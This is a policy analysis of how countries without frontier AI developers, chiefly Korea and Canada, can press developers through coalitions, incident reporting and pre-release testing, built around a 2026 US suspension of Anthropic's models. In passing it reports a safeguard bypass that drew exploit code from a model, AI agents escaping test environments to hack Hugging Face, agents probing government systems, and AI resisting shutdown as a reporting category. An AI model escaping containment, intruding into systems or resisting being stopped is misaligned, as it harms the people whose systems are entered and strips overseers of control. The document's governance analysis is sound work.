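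Ten governments, including Korea, Japan, the Emirates and Britain, signed another declaration in San Francisco on 15 November. It proposes working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs and technology security, but does not specify how members will carry out their commitments (Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)). The Netherlands did not sign, although Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts it as a founding member. Bean reports complaints that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada.

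The suppliers have joined a group that asks them to protect technology and encourage growth, but have not used their membership to ask for safety rules. Korea could propose a safety rule in the working group on technology security, perhaps a common way to report attempts to steal a model. The United States might accept that, because it also worries about stolen models.

### The suspension of June 2026

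The suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed how quickly dependence can work against states without frontier AI developers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. The company had to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

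According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

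Anthropic argued that this did not justify recalling the model. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was, however, defending its own product. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *Who pulls the plug* (2026) that Anthropic had described its new models as exceptionally dangerous but then played down a failure of their safeguards. The firm also pointed out that Anthropic had been in a dispute with the administration for months over military uses of its models, so the directive may not have been a purely technical decision.

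The motive made no difference to allies. British users lost access to Fable even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test its safeguards before release.

Access came back in stages, with American organisations first:

- On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.
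- On 30 June it lifted the export controls on both models.
- On 1 July Fable returned to users around the world. The day before, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos to its international partners.

The controls had lasted eighteen days. To end them, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the US government early access to important new models, staff to work beside its testers, computing power for its research, and quick warnings of serious safeguard failures.

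Other countries' testing institutes want much the same things. Washington obtained them within three weeks because it could close the company's entire market for the model. Allied governments use the safer product but gained no new right to test it.

### How allies reacted

European and Canadian politicians treated the suspension as a warning. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be a mistake for Canada not to "build out and diversify". President Macron called for a joint French and Indian effort on trustworthy AI. Two members of the European Parliament were angrier. Christophe Grudler, who is French, said the United States had a "kill-switch" over essential technology, and Bart Groothuis, who is Dutch, said Europe needed its own models to avoid "digital colonization".

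None of the leaders quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* threatened to withhold anything from the United States. France announced that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier, citing the suspension of Fable as a reason. Palantir may lose some business, but the switch would not have helped French users regain access to Fable.

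The second Pax Silica summit took place in Washington while the suspension was in force. The governments there could have asked for a promise of notice before any future suspension, but the joint statement contains no such promise. The European Commission signed the founding declaration that week, and its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signing as part of Europe's technological sovereignty.

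Allied complaints probably did little to restore access. The heads of American companies such as Nvidia and Adobe were lobbying for it, and Anthropic had made commitments that the administration could announce. Some governments may have pressed Washington in private, but the order in which access returned does not suggest it.

The next suspension could last longer. This one also cut off Americans, which is partly why American companies objected. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. If developers build such controls, Washington could cut off only foreigners, and allies would no longer have American customers pressing to restore access.

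### Building at home

One response is to depend less on American companies, because a government can't be sure of keeping a service that another government can stop in an evening. Mishcon de Reya calls this dependence a single point of failure. A domestic quarrel in Washington could also stop the service, even if the United States had no hostile intent.

A country that wants its own frontier model faces a much harder task. Britain has announced a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, while investors valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion in May. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest the difference in scale. Mishcon de Reya accepts that no British model competes with Fable and that the gap will not close quickly.

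A domestic model would also run on imported chips. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) points out that middle powers control neither computing power nor the leading models, so they depend on the great powers' trade policies for both. But depending on imported chips is safer than depending on a model that runs abroad. If the United States stops selling chips to Canada, those already in Canadian data centres will keep working, whereas Fable stopped working for Canadians within hours.

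A country can get most of the protection against being cut off without building a frontier model. Suppose a Canadian hospital network uses Fable to summarise patients' records. It could keep an open-weight model on Canadian computers and test it every few months on the same work. If the network lost access to Fable, the summaries might be worse, but the hospitals would not have to stop using AI. Alex Stamos, the security chief of Corridor, said even American companies were rushing to sign backup contracts for open-weight models from suppliers outside the United States.

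Chatham House recommends that governments mixing suppliers in this way set money aside and negotiate with alternative suppliers before they need them. It warns that mixing suppliers takes technical skill, and that buying from American, Chinese and European companies at once may make all of them suspicious. For Canada or Korea, it still seems worthwhile in hospitals, banks and public services, but not in every office that uses a chatbot.

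### Becoming too costly to cut off

The other response is to make the United States depend on its allies as much as they depend on it. AI Frontiers argues that if the great powers restrict their best models to a trusted circle, a middle power should be so embedded in their supply chains that excluding it would be "prohibitively costly". It adds that the middle power should guard the technology well enough to be trusted with it. Chatham House similarly suggests that countries specialise in one or two inputs and exchange them for guaranteed access.

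This is more realistic than competing with American developers, and it could work because, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out, American chip designers and cloud companies themselves rely on Asian factories and memory. The paper argues that sovereignty should not mean self-sufficiency, which nobody in this industry has.

The June suspension is evidence against relying on dependence alone. Korea supplied most of the world's HBM, and the Netherlands all of its EUV machines, yet the directive exempted neither Koreans nor the Dutch. Perhaps officials acted in a hurry and did not consider the supply chain, but dependence can only restrain a government whose officials think about it before they act.

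Written terms would help reduce the risk of being cut off. Chatham House advises countries that align with a superpower to specify guarantees of access and the conditions for suspending them. An agreement might promise thirty days' notice except in an emergency, and keep hospitals and power companies connected for longer. The guarantee would have to come from the US government, because a developer can't promise to disobey government orders. Mishcon de Reya notes that most AI suppliers' contracts already let them suspend service to comply with regulations.

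A country can pursue both responses, but it should arrange the backup first because it can do so without anyone's permission. A government whose hospitals can manage without Fable for a month can also negotiate more calmly over everything else.

### When an input is a usable lever

HBM and EUV machines work mainly as deterrents, because a threat to withhold them is believable only from a country with little left to lose. Korea might be in that position if the United States cut it off from advanced chips for years, which may discourage Washington from doing so. But the risk of an embargo did not prevent an eighteen-day suspension, and it is very unlikely to get Korea a role in writing American safety standards.

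An input gives a government more useful leverage when the government can withhold a small part of it for a limited time, at little cost to its own companies. The request should also be small. Withholding help with US export controls may work better for allies than withholding goods. Washington wants that help badly enough that Congress is considering a law to force it, the MATCH Act, and officials who process licences slowly lose much less than a company that loses its customers. Before agreeing to a new control on sales to China, Korea could ask for notice of any suspension that affects Koreans. This approach may stop working if Congress compels allies to help instead of asking them.

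Developers can easily find other sites and electricity, but a government can attach conditions to its own without threatening anyone. How much it can ask depends on how much better its site is than the next one. Suppose building in Quebec saves a developer $50 million a year (an invented figure) compared with its best alternative. The developer should accept conditions that cost less than that, such as sending incident reports to Canada's testing institute, and build elsewhere if they cost more. Quebec would need to put those conditions in the first agreement, before other provinces and countries make their offers.

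## Building a coalition that holds together

Governments that compete for the same data centre tend to undercut one another's conditions. Governments that make a joint request are harder to play off against one another, but they have to decide how many members the group needs, what to ask for, what resource to share, and how to stop a member from taking a separate deal.

### Size, request and shared resource

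A coalition needs enough members that a developer would lose more by refusing all of them than by agreeing. Beyond that point, a new member may bring legitimacy or a useful skill, but it can also object to the text. If all the governments negotiate with each other, growing from five members to twenty raises the number of pairs from ten to 190.

The coalition should request something that developers and scientists already partly accept, such as a shared system for reporting AI incidents. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Yoshua Bengio told a UN Security Council briefing on 23 September 2026 that AI incidents need a common definition and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI urged accurate and rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents. Bengio warns that companies could lose control of their models,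 yet he and Altman, who runs one of those companies, wanted much the same thing. Incident reporting also would not require anyone to pause development.

Countries without frontier developers can also contribute to an incident system, because governments hold evidence about incidents in their own systems that a developer may not have. On the day of the briefing, for example, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

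Members could also share test results, computing power or access to their markets. A shared resource does most to hold a group together when members can deny it to a country that leaves. They can withhold test results and incident reports, but not a safer model, because the developer sells it to everyone.

### When one member leaves

Suppose four countries ask a developer to let their testers examine each new model for six weeks before release. The delay would cost the developer $300 million a year (all figures in this example are invented). Its yearly profit is $150 million in country A, $120 million in B, $80 million in C and $50 million in D, and it believes all four countries would shut it out if it refused. No country could get the developer to agree alone, but together they put $400 million a year at risk, so it agrees.

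| Who leaves | Profit still at risk, $ million | Six weeks of tests (cost 300) | Three weeks of tests (cost 160) |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Nobody | 400 | Developer agrees | Developer agrees |
| C | 320 | Developer agrees | Developer agrees |
| B | 280 | Developer refuses | Developer agrees |
| A and B | 130 | Developer refuses | Developer refuses |

Early testing is worth $40 million a year to each member because it prevents some accidents. Membership costs each member $10 million in staff and strained relations with Washington, which leaves a gain of $30 million. The United States now offers B better access to chips, worth $45 million a year, if it leaves. B's departure would end the six-week tests and forfeit its $30 million gain, but B leaves because the chip access is worth more.

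A member stays if

benefit − cost + side payment ≥ separate deal − penalty for leaving.

To keep B in the coalition, the side payment and the penalty have to add up to at least $15 million. A, C and D could pay B $6 million each. B would then have $48 million by staying, and the other three would keep $24 million each instead of losing everything. Alternatively, the members could agree in advance that anyone who leaves loses access to a shared supercomputer. B would then stay if it valued that access at more than $15 million a year.

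C is harder to keep, although its market is smaller. If C leaves, the tests continue and C still benefits from the safer model. It would have $85 million outside the group and $30 million inside, so the others would have to pay it $55 million to stay. They would probably let it go, but would then need every remaining member.

Members can narrow this gap by keeping part of the benefit for themselves. If $30 million of the $40 million came from detailed results that only members receive, C would have $55 million after leaving instead of $85 million. Keeping C in the coalition would then take $25 million.

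The coalition can't outbid Washington indefinitely. A, C and D gain $90 million between them, so the largest offer to B that they could match is $120 million. A tariff threat can cost B much more than that, as Canada learned over its digital services tax. Asking for less is a better defence. If the members ask for only three weeks of tests, the developer will still agree even after any one of them leaves, so Washington has to win over at least two.

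Countries may also hesitate to go first, so the members could agree that their rules take effect only once countries accounting for $350 million of the developer's profit have passed them. The tax havens used a similar condition to avoid acting, by making their promises depend on every other country making the same one. A threshold below full membership avoids this problem because the others would still be bound if D stayed out.

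Washington already makes offers to individual countries, though not to break up a safety coalition. Panama joined Pax Silica in June 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that days later the State Department invited applications for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The plan is to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. A government that has to choose between such a project and a vague promise of safer AI may well take the project.

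### Canada's separate partnerships

Mark Carney's government describes its approach as "variable geometry", which means working with a different group of countries on each issue. The phrase appears in *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), a summary of the Canada-EU summit in Montreal at the end of October.

The most concrete result for AI was that Canada joined the EU's joint supercomputer programme, which gives Canadian researchers and businesses access to JUPITER, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. The two sides also finished negotiating agreements on digital trade and competition.

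Other results were less definite. In their *Joint Statement* (2026), Canada and the EU promised to work together on the technologies behind AI, including cloud services, computing infrastructure, data and models. Carney wants Canada to become the EU's first associate member, but the two sides have set their 2027 summit as the deadline for defining the closer relationship, according to Xinhua's *Canada-EU summit closes with launch of "Alliance for the Future"* (2026).

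The summit built on the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025), from the meeting held in Montreal in December 2025. Portugal Global's *European Union and Canada strengthen their digital partnership* describes a memorandum on AI that the partners signed the same month, covering standards, regulation, skills and adoption. The memorandum is the closest the Canada–EU track comes to rules for models, but it is an agreement to cooperate, not a request to any developer.

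Canada has made separate AI arrangements with Germany and Britain. According to Global News, Canada and Germany signed an AI declaration at the Munich Security Conference, where they also launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to reduce their dependence on others for technology. On 13 October, during a ministerial visit to London, Canada renewed its AI security partnership with Britain (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026)).

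These groups form quickly because each includes only governments that want to join, but they are also easy to leave. If Canada and Germany fell out over AI, Canada's security partnership with Britain would continue, so neither country would lose much. The alliance with the EU could last longer because it also covers trade, energy, finance and defence. The EU could, for instance, make access to JUPITER depend on sharing incident reports. But linking issues this way would make the next agreement harder to reach, and Canada would have reason to ask for something in return.

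A small group can also lose interest in its own work. The G7 updated the reporting framework of its Hiroshima process in May 2026. Tanner and colleagues note that the G7 leaders did not mention the process in their texts at Évian the next month.

### Britain as convenor

Larger groups need someone to organise them. If one of twenty members acts as convenor and collects the other governments' views, nineteen bilateral talks can replace 190. The convenor also drafts the text and keeps the timetable, which gives it influence even though it has no extra vote.

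Britain has a strong claim to this role in AI. It coordinates the international network of testing institutes, and its own institute has more money and experience than the others. It will also hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to bring AI standards to the group. Canada is an obvious first ally because the two countries have renewed their partnership.

The main argument against Britain as chair is its dependence on the United States. In September 2026 the US government kept new models from British testers for seventeen days, and a coalition that relied on those testers would have lost its source of evidence too. Britain might also soften a text to protect its trade or intelligence ties with the United States. The members could reduce both risks by appointing a co-chair, such as Canada or France, and by running tests in several countries.

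France is also a competitor for the role, since it convened the Security Council briefing and hosted the Paris Call. If both countries start a process on incident reporting, the same few experts from smaller ministries will have to follow two sets of meetings.

The G20 presidency will be of limited help to Britain, because the United States and China are both members and the group works by consensus. Britain would do better to agree definitions of AI incidents with a dozen willing countries first, and then ask the G20 only to endorse them. If the United States or China refused, the dozen could still use the definitions. Korea takes over the presidency in 2028, so Britain and Korea could plan the work over two years.

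### Voting at the United Nations

Every country has a place in the United Nations, and none has a veto in the General Assembly. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states did not vote.

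The American delegate called the panel and the related Global Dialogue on AI Governance "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel and objected only to the expert whom Russia had nominated. Canada and Korea joined an EU statement welcoming the panel.

The United States could not stop the panel, but the panel has no power over American companies. Its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*. The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The first report estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

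The panel can still help a coalition by giving every government the same account of an event. In September it described how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A small ministry could not have investigated this itself, but it can now cite a UN document when asking for better incident reporting.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and was open to all 193 member states, companies, researchers and civil society. The Dialogue meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, when its new co-chairs are expected to work towards common understandings on priority areas, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The Assembly has not yet authorised a third session, so a coalition that wants the UN to endorse its definition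 of an incident should have a draft ready by spring.

The Security Council has the most legal power, because its resolutions can bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. Korea held the Council's presidency when the Council debated AI in September 2025. A year later, France used its presidency to call the first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Executives from three leading AI companies spoke, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The meeting was a briefing, so the Council did not vote.

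The frontier states disagreed at that meeting. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China is not opposed to oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). While the United States holds its position, Chinese support cannot get a binding resolution through the Council. The likely American veto also makes it easier for China to support oversight in general.

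### Wide membership and different aims

A process open to every state tends to produce weak texts. The Center on International Cooperation points out that the Global Dialogue's inclusiveness makes it legitimate but also makes agreement on substance harder. Before the New Delhi summit, Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) similarly suggested that the event was too crowded to produce a meaningful governance agreement.

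Wide membership can also make a text too ambitious. Most countries have no frontier developer, so a strict limit on training would not directly affect their companies. They could easily agree on a limit that neither the United States nor China would accept.

One solution is to start with a small group and let others join later, as the Basel Committee did with its 1988 accord. But that left most countries following rules they had not helped write. An AI coalition could avoid some resentment by including a few poorer countries from the start. Kenya, which has already written tasks for the network's joint tests, is an obvious candidate. The founders should also publish what later applicants must do to join.

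Members also want different things. Tanner and colleagues report that in the more than 1,500 written submissions sent before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first. Most of the other groups put safety first. Campaigners who assume that governments share the movement's priorities will therefore misjudge what governments want from a coalition.

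The United States and China both make offers that suit governments without frontier AI developers. At the Pax Silica summit in June, the American official Jacob Helberg said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). China presents its World AI Cooperation Organization as a way for countries to innovate together. A coalition that offers its members only new safety duties will struggle to compete with either offer.

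Members of a coalition can make a single request of outsiders while offering each other different kinds of help. Suppose they ask developers only to report incidents promptly. Canada could offer Kenya time on its computers, Kenya could supply tests in Kiswahili, and Korea could train the staff who investigate incidents. These are side payments, but a minister can defend them at home more easily than a cash transfer.

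### Treaties that put Washington and Beijing first

Some proposals would give the main decisions to the two frontier states, the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The two states would be the only initial members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement.

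Other countries would be invited to join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure. If these incentives were not enough, they could face economic sanctions. The proposal also limits how many parties must agree to change the treaty, so that the rules can keep up with the technology. The treaty's limits would apply to Mistral and Cohere as much as to OpenAI, but France and Canada would have no vote on them unless the Council later expanded.

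The practical case for this design is that the two states have about 90% of the computing power, by the UN panel's estimate, and that an agreement needing 193 signatures for every change would soon be out of date. The design would also do more for safety than any voluntary declaration, if the two governments signed up to it. Its drafters accept that the political will does not yet exist.

Under the proposal, states with "specific leverage over AI development" may join the Council. Korea and the Netherlands have the best claim, because the treaty's inspectors would need their help. Both countries could ask for seats before agreeing to inspections. Kenya and Peru have no comparable leverage, but a coalition could ask for one seat that rotates among its members, an arrangement some officials wanted at Basel.

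### Countries that both powers want

Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that rivalry between the United States and China can give other countries more influence. Tran calls these countries "technological swing states", meaning middle powers with technical ability and some freedom to choose their partners. The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody, including the developer, can fully explain why a large model behaves as it does.
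2. Regulators therefore rely on procedures such as tests, audits and certificates. Drug regulators did something similar when they approved medicines on the evidence of trials without fully understanding how the medicines worked.
3. Authority moves towards whoever runs the checks that others trust.
4. The United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's capabilities or promises, so a capable third country can do it for them.

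Tran describes three ways to use this position. A country can delay commitments and keep its options open, side with one power on only some issues, or translate between systems of rules.

The first three steps are convincing, since American, European and Chinese rules all rely heavily on procedures. The last step is less certain because the two powers can also talk directly. In October 2026 the Center on International Cooperation counted "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" among the main developments in AI governance. Tran also accepts that lasting non-alignment is increasingly difficult, and Washington has reportedly told partners that they cannot belong to both Pax Silica and China's new organisation.

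Two governments making a direct deal still need to classify the same event in the same way. Neither will want to adopt the other's definitions, but both might accept definitions that a dozen other countries had already tested on real incidents. A broker such as Singapore would then offer the coalition's work as well as its own reputation.

A country that both powers want is also the most likely to receive a separate offer. The coalition could require any member that receives one to tell the others and wait 60 days before accepting. In the earlier example, the wait would give A, C and D time to find $6 million each.

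## Worked plans for Korea and Canada

A coalition needs somebody to make the first request. Korea and Canada could each do so in 2027, although they have very different things to offer. The plans below apply the evidence from finance and AI to the two countries. Neither plan is government policy.

### Canada's record

Canada was the first country to publish a national AI strategy, in 2017, but has often changed course since, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*. In 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have placed duties on "high-impact" systems but left the definition of that term to later regulations. ChatGPT came out a few months later, and in late 2023 the government proposed amendments to bring general-purpose systems into the bill. Critics said the bill was vague and the public had too little say in drafting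 it. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

Since then Canada has preferred laws against particular harms. In June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-34, which is mainly meant to protect children. The bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly, for example by reducing the risk of harmful content (paNOW, *Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media, regulate chatbots*, 2026).

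Prime Minister Mark Carney unveiled the wider plan, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promises C$50 million to expand the country's AI safety institute, less than half of what Britain's institute has for a single year. It mentions incident reporting as one way to help people judge which systems are safe, but none of the actions listed under that heading would require companies to report anything.

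Critics object that Canada's AI strategy is largely voluntary and puts nobody in charge of coordinating national security across its six parts. The Canadian Press called it "light on timelines and details" in *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (Darpan Magazine, 2026).

The strategy is also inconsistent on computing power. It calls for infrastructure that a foreign government cannot restrict or withdraw, a sensible aim given that Washington suspended Anthropic's models eight days later. But it also estimates that Canada's commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030, and that large foreign cloud companies will supply much of it. The federal government has committed a little over C$2 billion to computing. Meta alone is spending more than C$13 billion on one data centre in Sturgeon County, north of Edmonton, and that figure excludes the chips and the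 power plant, according to the Government of Alberta's *By the numbers*.

Canada's main weakness is its dependence on trade with the United States, which bought nearly 72% of its goods exports in 2025. Tariff talks collapsed in August 2026, and the United States put 50% tariffs on $20 billion of Canadian goods. *U.S. and Canada fall deeper into a trade war with new tariffs* (Wiseman and Gillies, 2026) reports that President Trump imposed the tariffs under Section 338 of a 1930 law, which no president had used to impose tariffs before. Section 338 allows tariffs of up to 50% on countries that the president finds are discriminating against American businesses. An AI rule that applied mostly to American companies could give him another reason to use it.

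Canada responded in September with tariffs on C$27.6 billion of American goods. It now hopes for a preliminary deal at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Percival, 2026, *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks*). Without one, American tariffs on Canadian cars could double to 50% on 1 January.

### Korea's record

Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, set up in September 2025, finished a domestic action plan the following February with 99 tasks and 326 policy recommendations, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Ministries with that much to do are unlikely to take on a demanding diplomatic campaign as well, so any request they make to a foreign developer has to take little work.

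Korean companies such as Naver and Kakao build their own general-purpose models, though none has reached the frontier. MLex's *South Korea weighs frontier AI project amid fears of tighter global controls* reports that the government is considering a project to match Mythos or the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3, because it expects access to such models to become harder. If the project worked, it would reduce Korea's dependence on foreign models, but it would cost far more than testing other companies' models and take longer to produce results.

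Korea relies on the United States for defence against North Korea and as a market for a large share of its exports. In its 2025 trade deal with the United States, it promised that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies. It is therefore safer for Korea to ask American developers to cooperate voluntarily than to impose requirements on them.

Korea has avoided choosing a side on international rules. In December 2025 it signed the founding declaration of the American-led Pax Silica, but in 2026 it joined a statement welcoming the UN's scientific panel on AI, which the United States had voted against. It was not among the first signatories of the Paris Call. *Brokerage in the Black Box* offers a reason for such caution: a country that commits itself early can end up tied to the wrong technology or rules. But while a country waits, others may write the rules.

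Korea has been less cautious about asking for information. When government testing institutes met in Seoul in July, delegates wanted earlier notice from the US government if it restricted another model. Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of Korea's institute, said the limits on Mythos had unsettled his counterparts (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*).

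### The two plans

| | Korea | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest lever | Expertise in testing models in Korean, plus a fast-growing market | Conditions on public money, building sites and power |
| Narrow request | Seven days with each new model before its release in Korea | A report of each serious AI incident within 72 hours |
| Whom to ask | OpenAI, then Anthropic | Cohere and federally backed data centres, then Meta |
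| First partners | Britain and Japan | Alberta, then Norway and Finland |
| What to offer | Test results, secrecy until release, less paperwork under Korean law | Prompt decisions, one simple form, confidentiality |
| Likely retaliation | Washington delays access or cites Korea's trade promise | Tariffs, especially on cars |
| What should be visible after twelve months | One foreign model tested before release, and a documented change to it | A signed clause and the first quarterly reports |
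| Step most likely to fail | Getting a fixed number of days | Extending the clause from Cohere to Meta |
| Early sign of failure | The draft says "where feasible" instead of "seven days" | Alberta approves the next large site without the clause |

Memory chips are missing from Korea's column because a threat to withhold them would not be believable over a request this small.

### Korea: a week with the model

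By August 2026, Korea's institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, all of them after release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). The science ministry had no legal or institutional channel for receiving an unreleased model, and did not answer when the newspaper asked whether it would create one. If the institute tests even one foreign model before release in 2027, that will be a clear change from this starting point.

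It also has agreements to build on. OpenAI signed one with the institute in June, after signing with the institute's counterparts in the United States, Britain and Japan. The Korea Times (2026) reports that the two will develop a way to assess safety that reflects Korean language and society. The ministry has a similar agreement with Anthropic that covers misuse in Korean and attempts to make AI agents misbehave, according to Digital Today. As described in these reports, neither agreement promises access before release.

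OpenAI is the better company to ask first, because its agreement is with the institute itself and Korea is an important market for it. An OpenAI executive told reporters that Korea was among the top five countries for adoption of the company's coding product, Codex (Korea JoongAng Daily's *OpenAI to expand Daybreak cybersecurity initiative to Korea*). He was promoting the product, but a company that advertises its growth in Korea will not want a public argument about safety there.

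The plan has four steps:

1. By February, the ministry gives the institute written authority to receive unreleased models, with rules on who may use them and when the institute must return or delete them.
2. By April, the institute rehearses on an unreleased model from Kakao or Naver. This would reveal problems in its procedures, and show that Korean companies face the same tests as American ones.
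3. By June, OpenAI and the institute add a page to their agreement that promises seven days of access and lists the tests.
4. Korea then asks Anthropic to sign the same page.

The week should fall within the period when other governments are testing the model. If it came afterwards, OpenAI could release the model everywhere else and leave Koreans waiting. At a White House meeting in August, participants discussed giving American evaluators up to 30 days with the most dangerous closed models. Korea could ask for the last seven of those days. When Washington kept models from Britain in September, its stated reason was that American agencies should go first, and they still would under this schedule.

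A week is too short for a full study of hacking or biological weapons, but long enough to compare a model's behaviour in Korean and English. Suppose the institute sends a model 200 dangerous requests in each language. The model complies with 5% of them in English and 15% in Korean (both figures are invented). If p₁ and p₂ are those two rates and n is the number of requests in each language, the margin of error on the gap between them is roughly

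1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

That gives a margin of about six percentage points, so a gap of ten points is probably real. With only 30 requests in each language, the margin would be about 15 points, and the institute could not tell whether the language made a difference. The institute therefore needs a large set of translated and checked tasks before the week begins, and can start writing them now.

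In return, OpenAI would see the results first and have time to fix what the institute found. The ministry could also accept the tests as part of the evidence that Korea's AI law requires for high-performance models. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, from the US International Trade Administration, already tells American companies to assess compliance before launch, so a check at that stage should not surprise them.

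Britain can advise on handling unreleased models. Its institute helped organise a discussion of the International AI Safety Report in Seoul in May, according to the Korea Development Institute's *‘2026 International AI Safety Report’ Presentation and Discussion Event Held*. Japan has its own agreement with OpenAI and could ask for the same week to run tests in Japanese. OpenAI might then prefer one arrangement for both countries to two negotiations.

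This plan is attractive because it requires very little. OpenAI would not have to delay a release, and Congress would not have to pass a law. A fault the institute found in Korean could also affect other languages that developers test less than English.

The main objection is that the plan may only lead OpenAI to filter Korean requests better. The company could block the 30 requests that its model answered in Korean and leave the model itself unchanged. People who write in Korean would be somewhat safer, but the model might be just as likely to help someone who rephrased the request. The institute can partly guard against this by keeping half its tasks secret and testing the model on them after the fix. Even so, the gain would be modest for anyone who cares most about models escaping human control.

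Another objection is that Korea may already be getting access by an easier route. Digital Today reports that OpenAI offers approved Korean organisations its latest cybersecurity models to find and repair weaknesses in their own networks. Korea's internet security agency was testing one of those models in June and waiting for access to Mythos. But using a model to defend a network is different from checking whether the model is safe to release, and the agency's access may come too late for the developer to change the model.

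Retaliation is unlikely while the arrangement stays voluntary. If Korea made the test compulsory, an American negotiator could cite the promise on digital rules and bring car tariffs back into the discussion. The more immediate danger is that Washington tells OpenAI to wait, as it did with Britain. Korea should ask the US government for consent before it signs, since a refusal in spring would do less damage than one in the week of a release.

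The third step is the most likely to fail. Companies readily sign general agreements, but a fixed number of days commits their engineers. If OpenAI's draft replaces "seven days" with "where feasible", the ministry will know by early summer that it has only another statement of good intentions. The ministry could then offer to start with one model instead of every model. If Seoul gets the next release only on launch day, weeks after London, the plan has failed for that model, even if both sides praise their cooperation.

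### Canada: reports in return for power

Canada recently learned about an AI incident late. According to the research firm Transluce, AI agents tried to get into the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June 2026. Transluce told the government on 28 September, four months after the first attempt. It said the agents' methods resembled earlier activity that it had traced to OpenAI, but it was not confident that OpenAI's agents were responsible this time. BNN Bloomberg's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had briefed officials. Canada found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems.

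Under this plan, companies report to Canada's AI safety institute after any of three events: an AI system enters a computer system without permission, an AI system resists an attempt to stop it, or somebody steals a trained model. The company sends a short notice within 72 hours and a full account within 30 days. If it fails to report, Canada withholds the next instalment of public money or the next stage of its power supply.

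The duty to report incidents has to fall on the company that runs the model. A data centre owner that rents out computers may not know what its tenants' AI agents are doing, so it would have to write the duty into each large tenant's lease. The duty should also cover incidents that affect Canada wherever the computers are. Otherwise a company could put its riskiest work in another country and have nothing to report.

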